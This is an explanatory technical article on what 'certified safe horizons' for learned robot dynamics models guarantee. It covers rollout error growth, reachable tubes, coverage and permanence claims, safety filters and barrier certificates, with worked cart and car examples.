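# Certified Safe Horizons for Learned Dynamics Models: What They Guarantee and What They Do Not

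## Learned transition models, rollouts and reachable sets

A transition model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers can write one by hand from the laws of mechanics or learn one from data, usually by fitting a neural network to recordings of the system in motion. Running the model repeatedly on its own output gives predictions further into the future, so a robot's control software can compare possible actions by their predicted results before the robot moves. The predictions tend to get worse the further ahead they go. A certified safe horizon is a number of steps for which, under stated assumptions, the predictions (or a plan that relies on them) stay accurate enough to use.

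Many researchers call such models world models, though they disagree on what the term covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey, found it applied to video generators, game-playing programs and robot controllers. Robot builders use world models to produce synthetic training data, test control policies before running them on hardware, and choose actions while the robot is running. Driving systems use them to forecast both the next moment of traffic and the longer route. The survey lists the accumulation of small prediction errors over many steps as an open problem. It reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

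### From recordings to a model

Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, trained models of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its state $x_t$ at step $t$ consists of position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and its action $a_t$ of the forces of the four motors. The real aircraft obeys some rule

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t),$$

which nobody can write down exactly, because drag, motor delay and worn propellers all enter into it. What engineers do have is recordings: a state, the action that followed, and the state that came next. The standard way to train a model $\hat f$ on $N$ such triples is to adjust its parameters until the average squared error

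$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| x_{i+1} - \hat f(x_i, a_i) \big\|^2$$

is as small as possible. Rao and colleagues took their triples from 20,000 simulated flights of ten seconds each, at twenty steps a second, and varied the mass, drag and thrust of the aircraft between flights. That comes to about four million steps, of which they kept a fifth aside for validation and testing.

In every term of that sum, the model starts from a true recorded state, never from one of its own predictions. A low score therefore means a low one-step error, which is the distance between the predicted and true next states when the model starts from the true current state.

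A quadrotor's instruments estimate its state more or less directly. When a robot has only camera images, the usual design puts an encoder before the transition model. The encoder turns an image, or a short history of images, into a vector called the latent state, and the transition model predicts the next latent state. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a system of this type. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the system from the published code, and this version turns each image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers.

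A latent state is a learned summary of past observations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cautions against equating it with the physical state. A summary that is sufficient to predict reward may omit a variable needed to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Distances between latent vectors are also not physical distances, so a gap of 0.1 does not mean 0.1 metres.

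### Planning with rollouts

A rollout is a run of the model on its own predictions under a given sequence of actions, and its horizon is the number of steps it covers. Planners use rollouts to try out actions without taking them. The quadrotor's planner follows the usual procedure. It adds random noise to its current plan to create 512 candidate action sequences of 15 steps each. The model produces a rollout for each candidate, covering 0.75 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step. The planner scores the rollouts by their distance from the desired flight path and the control effort they need, then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with better scores. The aircraft executes only the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner repeats the procedure from the newly measured state.

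Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning helps a lot because each plan starts from a fresh measurement, which removes the errors of the previous rollout. It does not correct the action already taken, which the planner chose based on all 15 predicted steps. Some systems also act for longer before using a new measurement. The planner in *LeWorldModel* executes several actions before it replans, and many recent robot policies output a fixed "chunk" of actions that the robot executes as a block. When developers use rollouts to train or evaluate a policy, the whole rollout runs without new measurements.

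A planner that picks the best-looking of several hundred rollouts tends to pick one that the model's errors make look better than it is. The Shanghai survey calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" for this reason. A model's average error on recorded flights can thus understate its error on the plans the planner chooses.

### Why one good step does not make fifty

The first step of a rollout starts from the true state $x_0$, so the prediction $\hat x_1 = \hat f(x_0, a_0)$ contains only the one-step error. The second prediction, $\hat x_2 = \hat f(\hat x_1, a_1)$, adds a new one-step error and starts from the predicted state $\hat x_1$ instead of the true state $x_1$. Depending on the dynamics, the existing error may grow, stay the same or shrink. After enough steps, the inputs may also be unlike any in the training data, and then the measured one-step error no longer describes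 the model's behaviour.

An error that grows by 10% at every step is about 117 times as large after fifty steps. If errors do not grow but always point the same way, fifty of them add up to fifty times the one-step error. Where the system pulls neighbouring states together, old errors fade. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this for a simulated spinning object, where prediction error fell late in the rollout, probably because the object had come to rest. In the same tests, a model with low error over short stretches showed exponential error growth over longer ones.

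Rao and colleagues measured how much error builds up when a model runs on its own predictions. They ran each model twice over the same flights, once with the true past states as input at every step and once with its own predictions, and divided the second error by the first. A ratio above 1 means the recursion added error, though the ratios are erratic at first because both errors are very small. For a model that predicts the physical state directly, the ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached roughly 2.4 by step 60, three seconds into the flight. For their latent model, it was about 1.4 at step 60. Rao and colleagues credit the latent space for the difference, but they also trained the latent model on 20-step rollouts, which may account for some of it. The direct model's predicted position was off by 8.80 metres on average, compared with 1.43 metres for the full system, in which a decoder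 with built-in equations of motion turns latent states back into positions.

Errors in long rollouts could come from feeding predictions back into the model or from the distant future being harder to predict. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that needs up to 16 small steps to predict two seconds ahead with one that covers the same time in a single large step. The small-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the large-step model was more accurate beyond one and a half seconds. Both were predicting the same future, so this is what one would expect if feeding predictions back in causes much of the error.

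A model's accuracy over a few steps is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy over many. *HaM-World* (2026) compares its model with the established TD-MPC2 on a simulated reaching arm. The new model's squared error was lower after three steps (1.28 against 3.34) but higher after twenty (14.05 against 3.68). Singh found a similar reversal in planning. He took three trained versions of the same model, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of up to seven, and used each to steer a point through two rooms connected by a door. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. For distant goals this pattern did not hold, and the two most accurate versions finished farther from the goal than random actions did. The test used one simple task and a single training seed, and a planner can fail for reasons other than rollout error, so the result is a reason for caution about one-step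 scores but does not measure how fast errors grow.

### Unsafe sets, reachable sets and tubes

A rollout predicts a single path, but safety depends on every state the system could reach. In a diagram of a cart on a straight track, the track is a horizontal line with a wall at its right end, and each row up is one step later. A short bar in the bottom row covers every position where the cart might start. The bar in the next row covers every position it could then reach in one step under the planned action, and so on up the diagram. Each bar is a reachable set, and the stack of bars is the reachable tube. A shaded column extending right from the wall marks the unsafe set, the states the cart must never enter. If no bar touches the column in any row up to row $T$, the plan is safe for $T$ steps.

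*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same idea. For a fixed plan of $T$ actions, a tube is a sequence of sets $\mathcal X_0, \dots, \mathcal X_T$. It is valid if every path that starts in $\mathcal X_0$ lies in $\mathcal X_t$ at each step $t$. A safety certificate also requires that no $\mathcal X_t$ overlap the unsafe set. If the sets are symmetric about a centre, it is enough for each set's radius to be smaller than the distance from its centre to the nearest unsafe state. That distance, measured from the predicted path, is the clearance.

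Computers can rarely find the exact reachable sets, so the standard practice is to compute somewhat larger sets that are certain to enclose them. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. If the enlarged bars miss the wall, the true ones do too, but if an enlarged bar touches the wall, the test is inconclusive because the overlap may lie entirely in the added margin. The paper deals with systems whose equations are known. With a learned model, the bars must also allow for the difference between the model and the real cart.

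### A cart with numbers

As a worked example, let the cart's state be its position along the track, in metres. Suppose a planner has produced a sequence of actions whose predicted path stays at least 0.1 metres from the wall, a distance called the clearance. Suppose also that the one-step error is at most 0.01 metres, so that from any real position of the cart, the model predicts the next position to within a centimetre. Finally, let the growth factor, an upper bound on how much one step can multiply the distance between two states, be 1.2. Given two different positions and the same action, the model then predicts next positions at most 1.2 times as far apart.

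The real cart cannot touch the wall while it stays within 0.1 of its predicted position. After one step, the gap between the real and predicted positions is at most 0.01. Each later step can multiply that gap by up to 1.2 and add up to 0.01. The certified safe horizon is the number of steps for which the gap is guaranteed to stay within 0.1. The figures 0.1, 0.01 and 1.2 are assumptions. For a real machine, someone would have to establish each of them, and the growth factor and one-step error would have to hold everywhere the cart and its predicted path might go.

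### Why anyone wants a certificate, and what planners use instead

Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If its latent state stops representing the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. By the time the sensors correct the mistake, the robot may be too close to stop. A car planning through traffic faces the same risk at higher speed. Huang and colleagues argue that when a robot executes a chunk of actions as a block, the check has to come before the first action. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) describes the current trade-off between certification and horizon length. Older, mostly linear methods had certified horizons of tens of seconds, too short for much strategic planning. Learned latent models run stably for far longer, but the evidence for this is only empirical, and operators of mission-critical equipment cannot yet rely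 on it.

For now, developers choose a fixed horizon by trial. In *ProWorld* (2026), a planner that steers toward a goal image succeeded in 66% of attempts with a horizon of 3 steps and 78% with 5. Success fell to 74% at 10 steps, 68% at 15 and 60% at 20. Short rollouts cover too little of the way to the goal and long ones contain too much error, so the planner uses 5 steps. Computing time can also limit the horizon. The quadrotor's onboard computer had ten milliseconds for each decision, and 512 rollouts of 20 steps took nearly all of that time.

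Five-step rollouts are common, but they do not reach far. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested how distant a target can be before such rollouts stop reliably ranking an expert's actions above random ones. Across sixteen tasks, the best result was about ten steps, or 30% of a typical 33-step demonstration. Longer rollouts shifted the limit. It is also hard to decide in advance how long a robot should follow a plan before replanning. In the experiments of *AdaReP* (2026), reusing a plan for a long time reduced performance only a little on some tasks but sharply on others, and no single setting was best for every task and model.

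A horizon tuned in this way reflects average success on the tuning tasks but does not bound the error at the last step of a particular plan. In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, Wang (2026) makes this criticism of a published 25-step horizon, calling it "one number for one distribution".

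## What a claim of a certified safe horizon can mean

Authors use the phrase "certified horizon" for at least four different claims. These claims differ in what they describe, which plans and starting states they cover, and how long they remain valid.

| Claim | What it describes | Plans | Starting states | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error claim: rollout error stays within the tolerance | The gap between model and real system | One | One | $H$ steps |
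| Tube claim: the reachable tube misses the unsafe set | The real system, if it differs from the model only within assumed limits | One | All in a region | $H$ steps |
| Coverage claim: an error or tube claim holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ | A new case drawn like the calibration data | Drawn with the case | Drawn with the case | $H$ steps |
| Permanence claim: the system can stay safe for ever | The real system, within similar limits | None fixed; a suitable action exists at every step | All in a region | Unlimited |

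### What each claim covers

An error claim concerns one starting state and one sequence of actions. If $x_t$ is the real state and $\hat x_t$ the predicted one, it has the form

$$\|\hat x_t - x_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t \le H,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, defines rollout error in this way, as a function of the start and the actions. Safety does not come into it yet: a model that predicts a crash to the millimetre satisfies the claim. It also covers too little for a planner, which relies on the model for every plan it compares. "Every plan has some horizon" is much weaker than "one horizon suits every plan". If a model stays accurate for 40 steps of gentle driving but only 5 of hard swerving, the horizon that holds for both is 5.

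For the tube claim, Huang and colleagues write $r$ for the difference between the real dynamics and the model's. They allow every $r$ that fits the data and stays within an assumed limit on how fast it can vary. With $\mathcal X_0$ for the region of possible starts and $\mathcal O$ for the unsafe set, the claim is

$$x_t \notin \mathcal O \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in \mathcal X_0,\ \text{every allowed } r \text{ and every } t \le H.$$

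A claim of a certified safe horizon applies to the real machine only if the machine's $r$ is among those allowed. If the only allowed $r$ is zero, the claim is about the model alone. The claim also assumes a fixed plan, so it no longer applies once the robot replans and changes an action.

A coverage claim attaches a probability to either of these. Wang uses conformal calibration, which sets a safety factor from held-out cases, to ensure that the certified horizon does not exceed the measured one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is over the draw of cases, so it describes the procedure, not any particular plan. For example, a certificate with 95% coverage could fail on every icy road if icy roads made up 5% of the cases.

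A guarantee also depends on what counts as one case. If each decision is safe with probability 99.9%, a robot that makes one decision a second has less than a 3% chance of getting through an hour safely, assuming independent failures. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026), which adds safety constraints to a trained robot policy, avoids this problem by calibrating on the largest forecast error in a whole episode, so its bound covers a violation at any time in the episode. The bound also has an uncalibrated second term for the chance that the robot's own motion departs too far from its prediction.

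The permanence claim rests on an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish two versions. A set $S$ is forward invariant if a given controller keeps the system in it. It is control invariant if some suitable action always exists:

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is an action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) \in S.$$

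If $S$ contains no unsafe state, the system can stay safe forever. With model error, the same action must keep the system in $S$ for every error within the limits. The claim does not guarantee that an arbitrary plan is safe, since a planner can still choose an action that leaves $S$.

### From a small error to a safe path

Getting from an error claim to a tube claim takes three premises: an error bound in physical units, a clearance larger than that error, and some control over what happens between steps. Let $\hat p_t$ be the predicted position, $p_t$ the real one, and suppose they are at most $\varepsilon$ metres apart. Suppose also that the clearance is at least $m$ metres, and let $q$ be any unsafe point. By the triangle inequality,

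$$\|p_t - q\| \;\ge\; \|\hat p_t - q\| - \|\hat p_t - p_t\| \;\ge\; m - \varepsilon.$$

If $m > \varepsilon$, the real position is safe. If this holds at every step up to $H$, it gives a tube claim for that plan and that one start. To cover a region of starts with a single predicted path, $\varepsilon$ must also account for the distance between the starts and how the dynamics change that distance over time.

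So far the argument covers only the sampled instants. A car at 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds moves 2 metres per step, so it could pass through a fence between two sampled positions that both look safe. Between samples the car can be up to 1 metre from the nearer sampled position, so the clearance has to exceed $\varepsilon$ by at least 1 metre. In general, the extra margin is half the top speed times the length of a step. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013), which plans the paths of robots through a crossing, first proves that the braking path is free of collisions at every time step, then separately proves that no collision happens between steps.

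The clearance condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A two-metre error parallel to the wall is harmless, while a five-centimetre error towards it may cause a collision. Huang and colleagues therefore project the state onto the coordinates that matter for safety and compare error with clearance only in those coordinates.

### When the error is in latent units

Wang measures rollout error as a Euclidean distance between latent vectors. Converting it into metres takes an assumption about the encoder. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states a suitable one, for use in planning: for all pairs of observations $o, o'$ that come up, with physical distance $d$ and encoder $E$,

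$$\underline{\kappa}\, d(o,o') \;\le\; \|E(o) - E(o')\| \;\le\; \overline{\kappa}\, d(o,o').$$

Safety depends on the lower constant $\underline\kappa$. A latent error of $\varepsilon$ allows a physical error of up to $\varepsilon/\underline\kappa$, provided the predicted latent is the encoding of some possible observation. For a latent error of 0.1, the physical error is at most 20 centimetres if $\underline\kappa = 0.5$ per metre, but could be as large as 50 metres if $\underline\kappa = 0.002$ per metre. If two different states share a latent vector, $\underline\kappa$ is zero and there is no bound.

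The constant can be tiny even if the latent state contains all the information one needs. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) prove in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that a linear decoder may recover the physical state exactly even when the correlation between latent and physical distances is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a latent state might consist of two numbers, the car's distance from the wall multiplied by 0.001 and a value that varies with the light. A decoder can recover the distance by multiplying the first number by 1,000. But driving 30 metres towards the wall changes that number by only 0.03, which may be less than a passing cloud changes the second.

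Measurements suggest that this is a practical problem. On five simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues found rank correlations between latent and task-state distance of 0.00 to 0.52 for LeWorldModel and 0.46 to 0.85 for DINO-WM, which is built on pretrained image features. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined LeWorldModel in the two-room task, where the image depends only on the agent's position. For one typical goal, latent distance correctly ordered most positions within 12 pixels of the goal (a rank correlation of 0.91), but the correlation over the whole arena was −0.17.

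Because agreement is good at short range, a bound in latent units may still pin down the position if the latent tolerance is small and no distant state lies within it. Someone would have to check this for each encoder. Singh also found that one encoder's latent space did reflect the wall. Positions on opposite sides of it were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as positions in the same room at equal physical distance. Singh measured this on a single checkpoint and did not repeat the measurement after correcting the training pipeline.

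These studies measured distances between states or to a goal. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested closeness to a hazard. Its safety filter for a simulated car treated a state as a failure if the state's latent vector was too similar to that of a forbidden image. With raw latent similarity, the filter's false positive rate was 48%. (Judging by how the figures change with the threshold, a false positive here is an unsafe state classified as safe.) Training an extra network on true positions, so that similarity followed physical distance, reduced the rate to 8.2%.

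Running the whole clearance argument in latent space would avoid the conversion. If the predicted latent vector is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the encoding of every unsafe state, and the latent error is at most $\varepsilon$, then the real state is safe. This holds for any encoder, but it requires knowing the encodings of all unsafe states, and in practice a classifier trained on examples has to stand in for them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) defines its failure set in latent space and warns that prediction errors can then make a safety filter overconfident in unsafe regions.

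The classifier can also fail when the model makes no prediction error, if the latent state doesn't encode the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Over 20 trials, a filter trained with both colour and infrared images always lifted the pan in time, while one trained with colour images alone failed 85% of the time. Temperature hardly shows in a colour image, so a model could predict its latent states perfectly and still fail to detect that the wax was overheating.

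### Safe for a second, certain to crash

Now take a case where the model is perfect and every distance is in metres. A car is driving at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It is safe for the next second, because even without braking it covers only 20 metres. A tube claim with a one-second horizon is true, with 10 metres to spare. But the distance the car needs to stop is

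$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

If the driver brakes fully from this moment on, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every constraint now, yet no sequence of actions from them avoids a later violation. Researchers in automated driving use the term "inevitable collision set" for the states from which a crash is bound to follow, and *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes avoiding this set as an accepted definition of safety.

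Replanning does not make up for the short horizon. Suppose the car checks ten times a second whether it can hold its speed for one more second. Every check succeeds until the wall is 20 metres away. If the car then brakes fully, it still hits the wall at about 14 m/s, faster than if it had braked at 30 metres.

A longer horizon helps up to a point. Under full braking the car covers 17.5 metres in one second, 30 in two, 37.5 in three and 40 in four, when it stops. So a one-second horizon identifies a crash as unavoidable only within 17.5 metres of the wall, and a three-second horizon only within 37.5. Extending the horizon past four seconds doesn't change which crashes it identifies as unavoidable. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the same convergence for fixed obstacles in general. As the horizon grows, the set of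 states that can avoid a collision within it approaches the largest set that can avoid one forever.

### Ending the plan somewhere safe

The standard response is to accept a plan only if it ends in an invariant set. For the car, this set can be the states where it is stopped short of the wall with the brakes on. No plan that starts 30 metres from the wall ends in one of those states, so the check fails immediately.

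Schoellig and colleagues describe a general form of this, the predictive safety filter. The filter takes an action proposed by a planner or a learned policy and searches for a sequence of $T$ actions that meets the constraints at every step and ends in the terminal set $S_f$, with a first action as close as possible to the proposed one. As in model predictive control, the system executes only the first action before the filter searches again. A simpler variant, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, and switches to it if that policy could not keep the system safe after the proposed action.

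An argument by induction extends the finite search to all future time. After the system takes the first action of a valid plan, the remaining $T-1$ actions are still valid. Adding one action from a controller that keeps the system inside $S_f$ gives a new $T$-action plan that also ends in $S_f$. So if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) uses this property, called recursive feasibility, to conclude that the system meets its constraints at all future steps.

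If the terminal set is safe but not strictly invariant, the search may fail even though it succeeded one step earlier. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) handles this by keeping the last verified plan and following it to its end. A robot that relies on such a backup must also sense far enough ahead. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) derives minimum planning and sensing horizons from the requirement that the robot can always brake to a stop within the space it has verified. If the car needs half a second to compute each plan, it travels 10 metres during that time and must sense the road at least 50 metres ahead.

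The horizon that matters for a learned model is therefore the time the system takes to reach the terminal set. The model has to be accurate over that horizon, and the controller in the terminal set has to tolerate the model's errors indefinitely. At 0.1 seconds per step, the car takes 40 steps to stop from 20 m/s. Wang certified horizons of 1 to 8 steps on object-manipulation tasks. Eight steps of 0.1 seconds would be enough to certify a stop only from speeds up to 4 m/s. The backup also depends on an accurate model of the brakes. If they deliver 4 m/s² on a wet road, the stopping distance is 50 metres, and a proof that assumes 40 metres no longer holds.

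A backup that stops a car keeps it from hitting a wall, but a truck can still hit the car. Moroncelli and Roveda check each block of actions together with a backup that holds position or brakes. They prove that, if the robot's own motion is predicted exactly, the backup keeps the robot clear of fixed obstacles indefinitely. For moving obstacles, the guarantee lasts only as long as the certified backup.

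The other limit is that a robot can be safe but stuck. In one of their experiments, a forbidden zone blocked one of two routes that a simulated wheeled robot had learned. Certified actions could lead the robot into a dead end, where its policy rarely proposed another certified action. When they also selected for actions likely to leave further certified actions available, the share of runs that completed the task without a violation rose from 81% to 99%.

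### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves a permanence claim without a long rollout. It is a function $b$ of the state that is negative at every unsafe state, together with a proof that the system cannot cross from $b \ge 0$ to $b < 0$. The idea goes back to a theorem by Mitio Nagumo in 1942. If the function serves to choose actions, and not only to verify a given controller, engineers call it a control barrier function. In discrete time, Schoellig and colleagues give the condition

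$$b(f(x,u)) - b(x) \;\ge\; -\alpha(b(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(s) \le s$. If $b(x) \ge 0$, then $b(f(x,u)) \ge b(x) - \alpha(b(x)) \ge 0$, and the same holds at the next step and every one after it. The certificate is valid if some available action meets the condition at every state with $b \ge 0$.

For the car, at distance $d$ from the wall and speed $v$, a natural choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

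$$b(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 30 metres and 20 m/s, $b$ is −10, so the car is already outside the certified set. Full braking keeps $b$ constant, since each metre travelled shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre. Driving on at 20 m/s reduces $b$ by 2 metres per step. With $\alpha(b) = 0.1\,b$, $b$ may fall by at most a tenth of its value at each step. At 60 metres and that speed, $b$ is 20, so the car may hold its speed. At 50 metres it has to brake at about half strength, and at 40 metres fully. A safety filter based on $b$ enforces this limit by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the planner proposes.

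This test uses only one-step predictions, so rollout error does not accumulate in it. But those predictions have to be accurate enough everywhere in the certified set, not just along one planned path. The test also needs a margin, because at $b = 0$ full braking only just satisfies the condition, and any error in the wrong direction breaks it. A designer could add one by computing $b$ as if the brakes could slow the car at only 4 m/s². If the actual figure is 5, full braking at 20 m/s raises $b$ by about half a metre per step, which can absorb some error. However, the car has to stay 10 metres farther from the wall at that speed, and the gain per step shrinks as the car slows down.

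Schoellig and colleagues note that finding $b$ is generally difficult for nonlinear systems, and that the resulting set is usually smaller than the true safe set. The largest safe set can be computed on a grid of states, but Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six state variables. Derajić instead trains neural networks to approximate the function, in most versions as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a correction that cannot be negative. The car's $b$ has this form, with the stopping distance as the correction. Even a badly trained network of this form cannot classify a point inside a represented obstacle as safe. It can still underestimate the correction, so Derajić calls the results "barrier candidates". If the network returned a correction of 8 metres instead of 40, the car 30 metres from the wall would get a value of +22, and the filter would let it drive on.

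## How one-step error bounds a horizon

In the cart example, each step can multiply the existing gap between the real and predicted positions by up to 1.2 and add up to 0.01 metres. The same reasoning applies to any system with a growth factor $L$ and an upper limit $\delta$ on the one-step error. With $e_t = \|\hat x_t - x_t\|$ for the rollout error after $t$ steps,

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \delta.$$

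The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0 = 0$. It follows that $e_1 \le \delta$, $e_2 \le L\delta + \delta$ and $e_3 \le L^2\delta + L\delta + \delta$. By step $H$, the error from the first step may have grown $H-1$ times, while the error from the last step has not grown at all. The sum is a geometric series:

$$e_H \;\le\; \delta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) \;=\; \begin{cases} \delta\,\dfrac{L^H-1}{L-1} & \text{if } L \ne 1,\\[2mm] H\delta & \text{if } L = 1. \end{cases}$$

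(An uncertain starting state adds a further term, $L^H e_0$.)

The smallest valid $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of the bound that also covers models with random outcomes. Venkatraman and colleagues gave a slightly looser bound in 2015 for models that predict a single next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the bound to explain why errors compound.

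The bound cannot be improved without more information. Suppose the cart's next position is 1.2 times its current position plus the action, and the model uses the same rule but adds 0.01. The rollout error then equals the bound at every step. Asadi and colleagues show that their version is tight in the same sense for linear models without randomness.

### Whose growth factor, and error on which states

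The predicted next state $\hat f(\hat x_t, a_t)$ and the real one $f(x_t, a_t)$ come from applying different functions to different states. A proof has to change the function and the state one at a time, but it can start with either.

Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, change the input first. Their intermediate point is $\hat f(x_t, a_t)$, the model's prediction from the true state:

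$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat x_t,a_t)-\hat f(x_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most } L_{\text{model}}\,e_t} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\hat f(x_t,a_t)-f(x_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{one-step error on a true state}}.$$

Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, instead go through $f(\hat x_t, a_t)$, the state the real system would reach from the predicted state:

$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat x_t,a_t)-f(\hat x_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{one-step error on a predicted state}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|f(\hat x_t,a_t)-f(x_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most } L_{\text{real}}\,e_t}.$$

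The version with the model's growth factor is usually easier to apply because engineers have the model and can study how it responds to small changes. They can also measure its one-step error on true states using held-out recordings. Zhao and colleagues give two conditions. The growth factor must hold between every true input and the predicted input that replaces it in the rollout, including inputs unlike any in the data. The one-step error must stay below $\delta$ along the path the real system takes under the plan. That path may differ from the recorded ones, so a low error on recordings does not guarantee that this condition holds. If the model takes several past states as input, the growth factor must cover the whole history, not just the newest state.

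The version of the bound that uses the real system's growth factor requires information that is harder to get. Nobody can write down $f$ exactly, and the one-step error must be measured at predicted states, which the real system may never have visited. An engineer can reset a simulator to such a state and measure the error there, but can rarely do this with a physical robot. For a latent model, there may be no function $f$ to bound, because two physical states with the same latent vector can lead to different next latent vectors.

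Asadi and colleagues prove both versions and use the smaller growth factor, which they can do because they assume that $\delta$ holds for all states and actions. When $\delta$ comes from measurements on only some states, it must be paired with the growth factor from the same version. Suppose a ball lies 1 centimetre from the top of a hill and its distance from the top grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. A model predicts that the ball is always at the top. Its output is the same for every input, so its growth factor is 0. Its one-step error on predicted states is 1.2 centimetres at the first step and 0 after that, since a ball exactly at the top would stay there. Combining this error with the model's growth factor gives a bound of 1.2 centimetres at every step, but after 13 steps the ball is more than 10 centimetres from the top.

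Collisions are a problem for both versions of the bound. If a cart clips an obstacle from one position but misses it from another a millimetre away, the real growth factor is very large. A smooth model can have a modest growth factor there, but then its one-step error near the obstacle is large.

$L$ and $\delta$ need only hold within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the predicted path, because the real state stays in that region as long as the error is within $\varepsilon$. For the cart, that means within 10 centimetres of each predicted position.

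Error growth measured on true states can badly misrepresent growth during a rollout, when the model runs on its own predictions. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (Biswas, 2026) compared five kinds of network on two chaotic systems. On true states, the LSTM, a network with an internal memory, appeared to shrink small gaps, because the largest eigenvalue of its derivative matrix was typically below 1 in size. During rollout, its gaps grew at one of the highest rates of the five. Biswas attributes this to large one-step errors, which carried the rollout to states where gaps expand. The memory could be another cause, because gaps can also persist there and the derivatives covered only the current state.

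### The cart when errors grow, persist or shrink

For $L$ above 1, solving the bound for the longest horizon within the tolerance gives

$$H = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + \varepsilon\,(L-1)/\delta\big)}{\ln L} \right\rfloor .$$

With $L = 1.2$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horizon is $\ln 3/\ln 1.2 = 6.03$, rounded down to 6 steps. The error bound is 0.010, 0.022, 0.036, 0.054, 0.074 and 0.099 over those steps, and 0.129 at the seventh.

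If $L = 1$, old errors neither grow nor shrink. The bound rises by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.1 after 10 steps. At that point the cart could touch the wall, so a designer who counts touching as a collision would stop at 9 steps.

If $L = 0.8$, the error never exceeds

$$\frac{\delta}{1-L} = \frac{0.01}{0.2} = 0.05,$$

because at that size each step removes a fifth of the old error, 0.01, and adds the same amount back. There is then no limit on the horizon, provided the clearance and the assumptions hold for the whole plan. Shrinking errors are no help if the tolerance is too small, though. With a tolerance of 0.04, the certified horizon would be 7 steps.

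A short test may not show which case applies because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, growth looks linear while $H\,|L-1|$ is small. With $L = 1.01$, the bound after 10 steps is 10.5 times the one-step error, compared with 10 times for $L = 1$. After 200 steps, it is about 632 times, compared with 200 times.

The growth factor can also change from step to step. Farzi, Michopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twin Generator for In Silico Clinical Trial Simulation*, use a version of the bound for this, in a model that predicts the course of dementia from visit to visit. Each step's error is multiplied only by the growth factors of later steps:

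$$e_H \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \delta_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{H} L_j .$$

The bound therefore depends on when a difficult step occurs. Suppose the cart has a growth factor of 1 at nine of ten steps and 3 at the other, perhaps because it crosses a bump. The final bound is 0.10 metres if the bump comes first, because there is no error yet to multiply, and 0.28 metres if it comes last. Using the worst factor, 3, for every step would give 295 metres.

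Another option is to take fewer, longer steps. Song and colleagues train a model to predict a whole block of future states in one call, partly to avoid compounding. The recurrence then applies between blocks, using the error and growth factor for a whole block. For the cart, five steps at 1.2 give a growth factor of about 2.49. If the error over a five-step block were at most 0.025, the bound after two blocks would be 0.087, enough to certify the state at step 10. The error at the steps within each block would need a separate check. Predicting a block directly does not by itself make the error small. If the block error were 0.074, the bound for five single steps, the bound after two blocks would exceed the tolerance.

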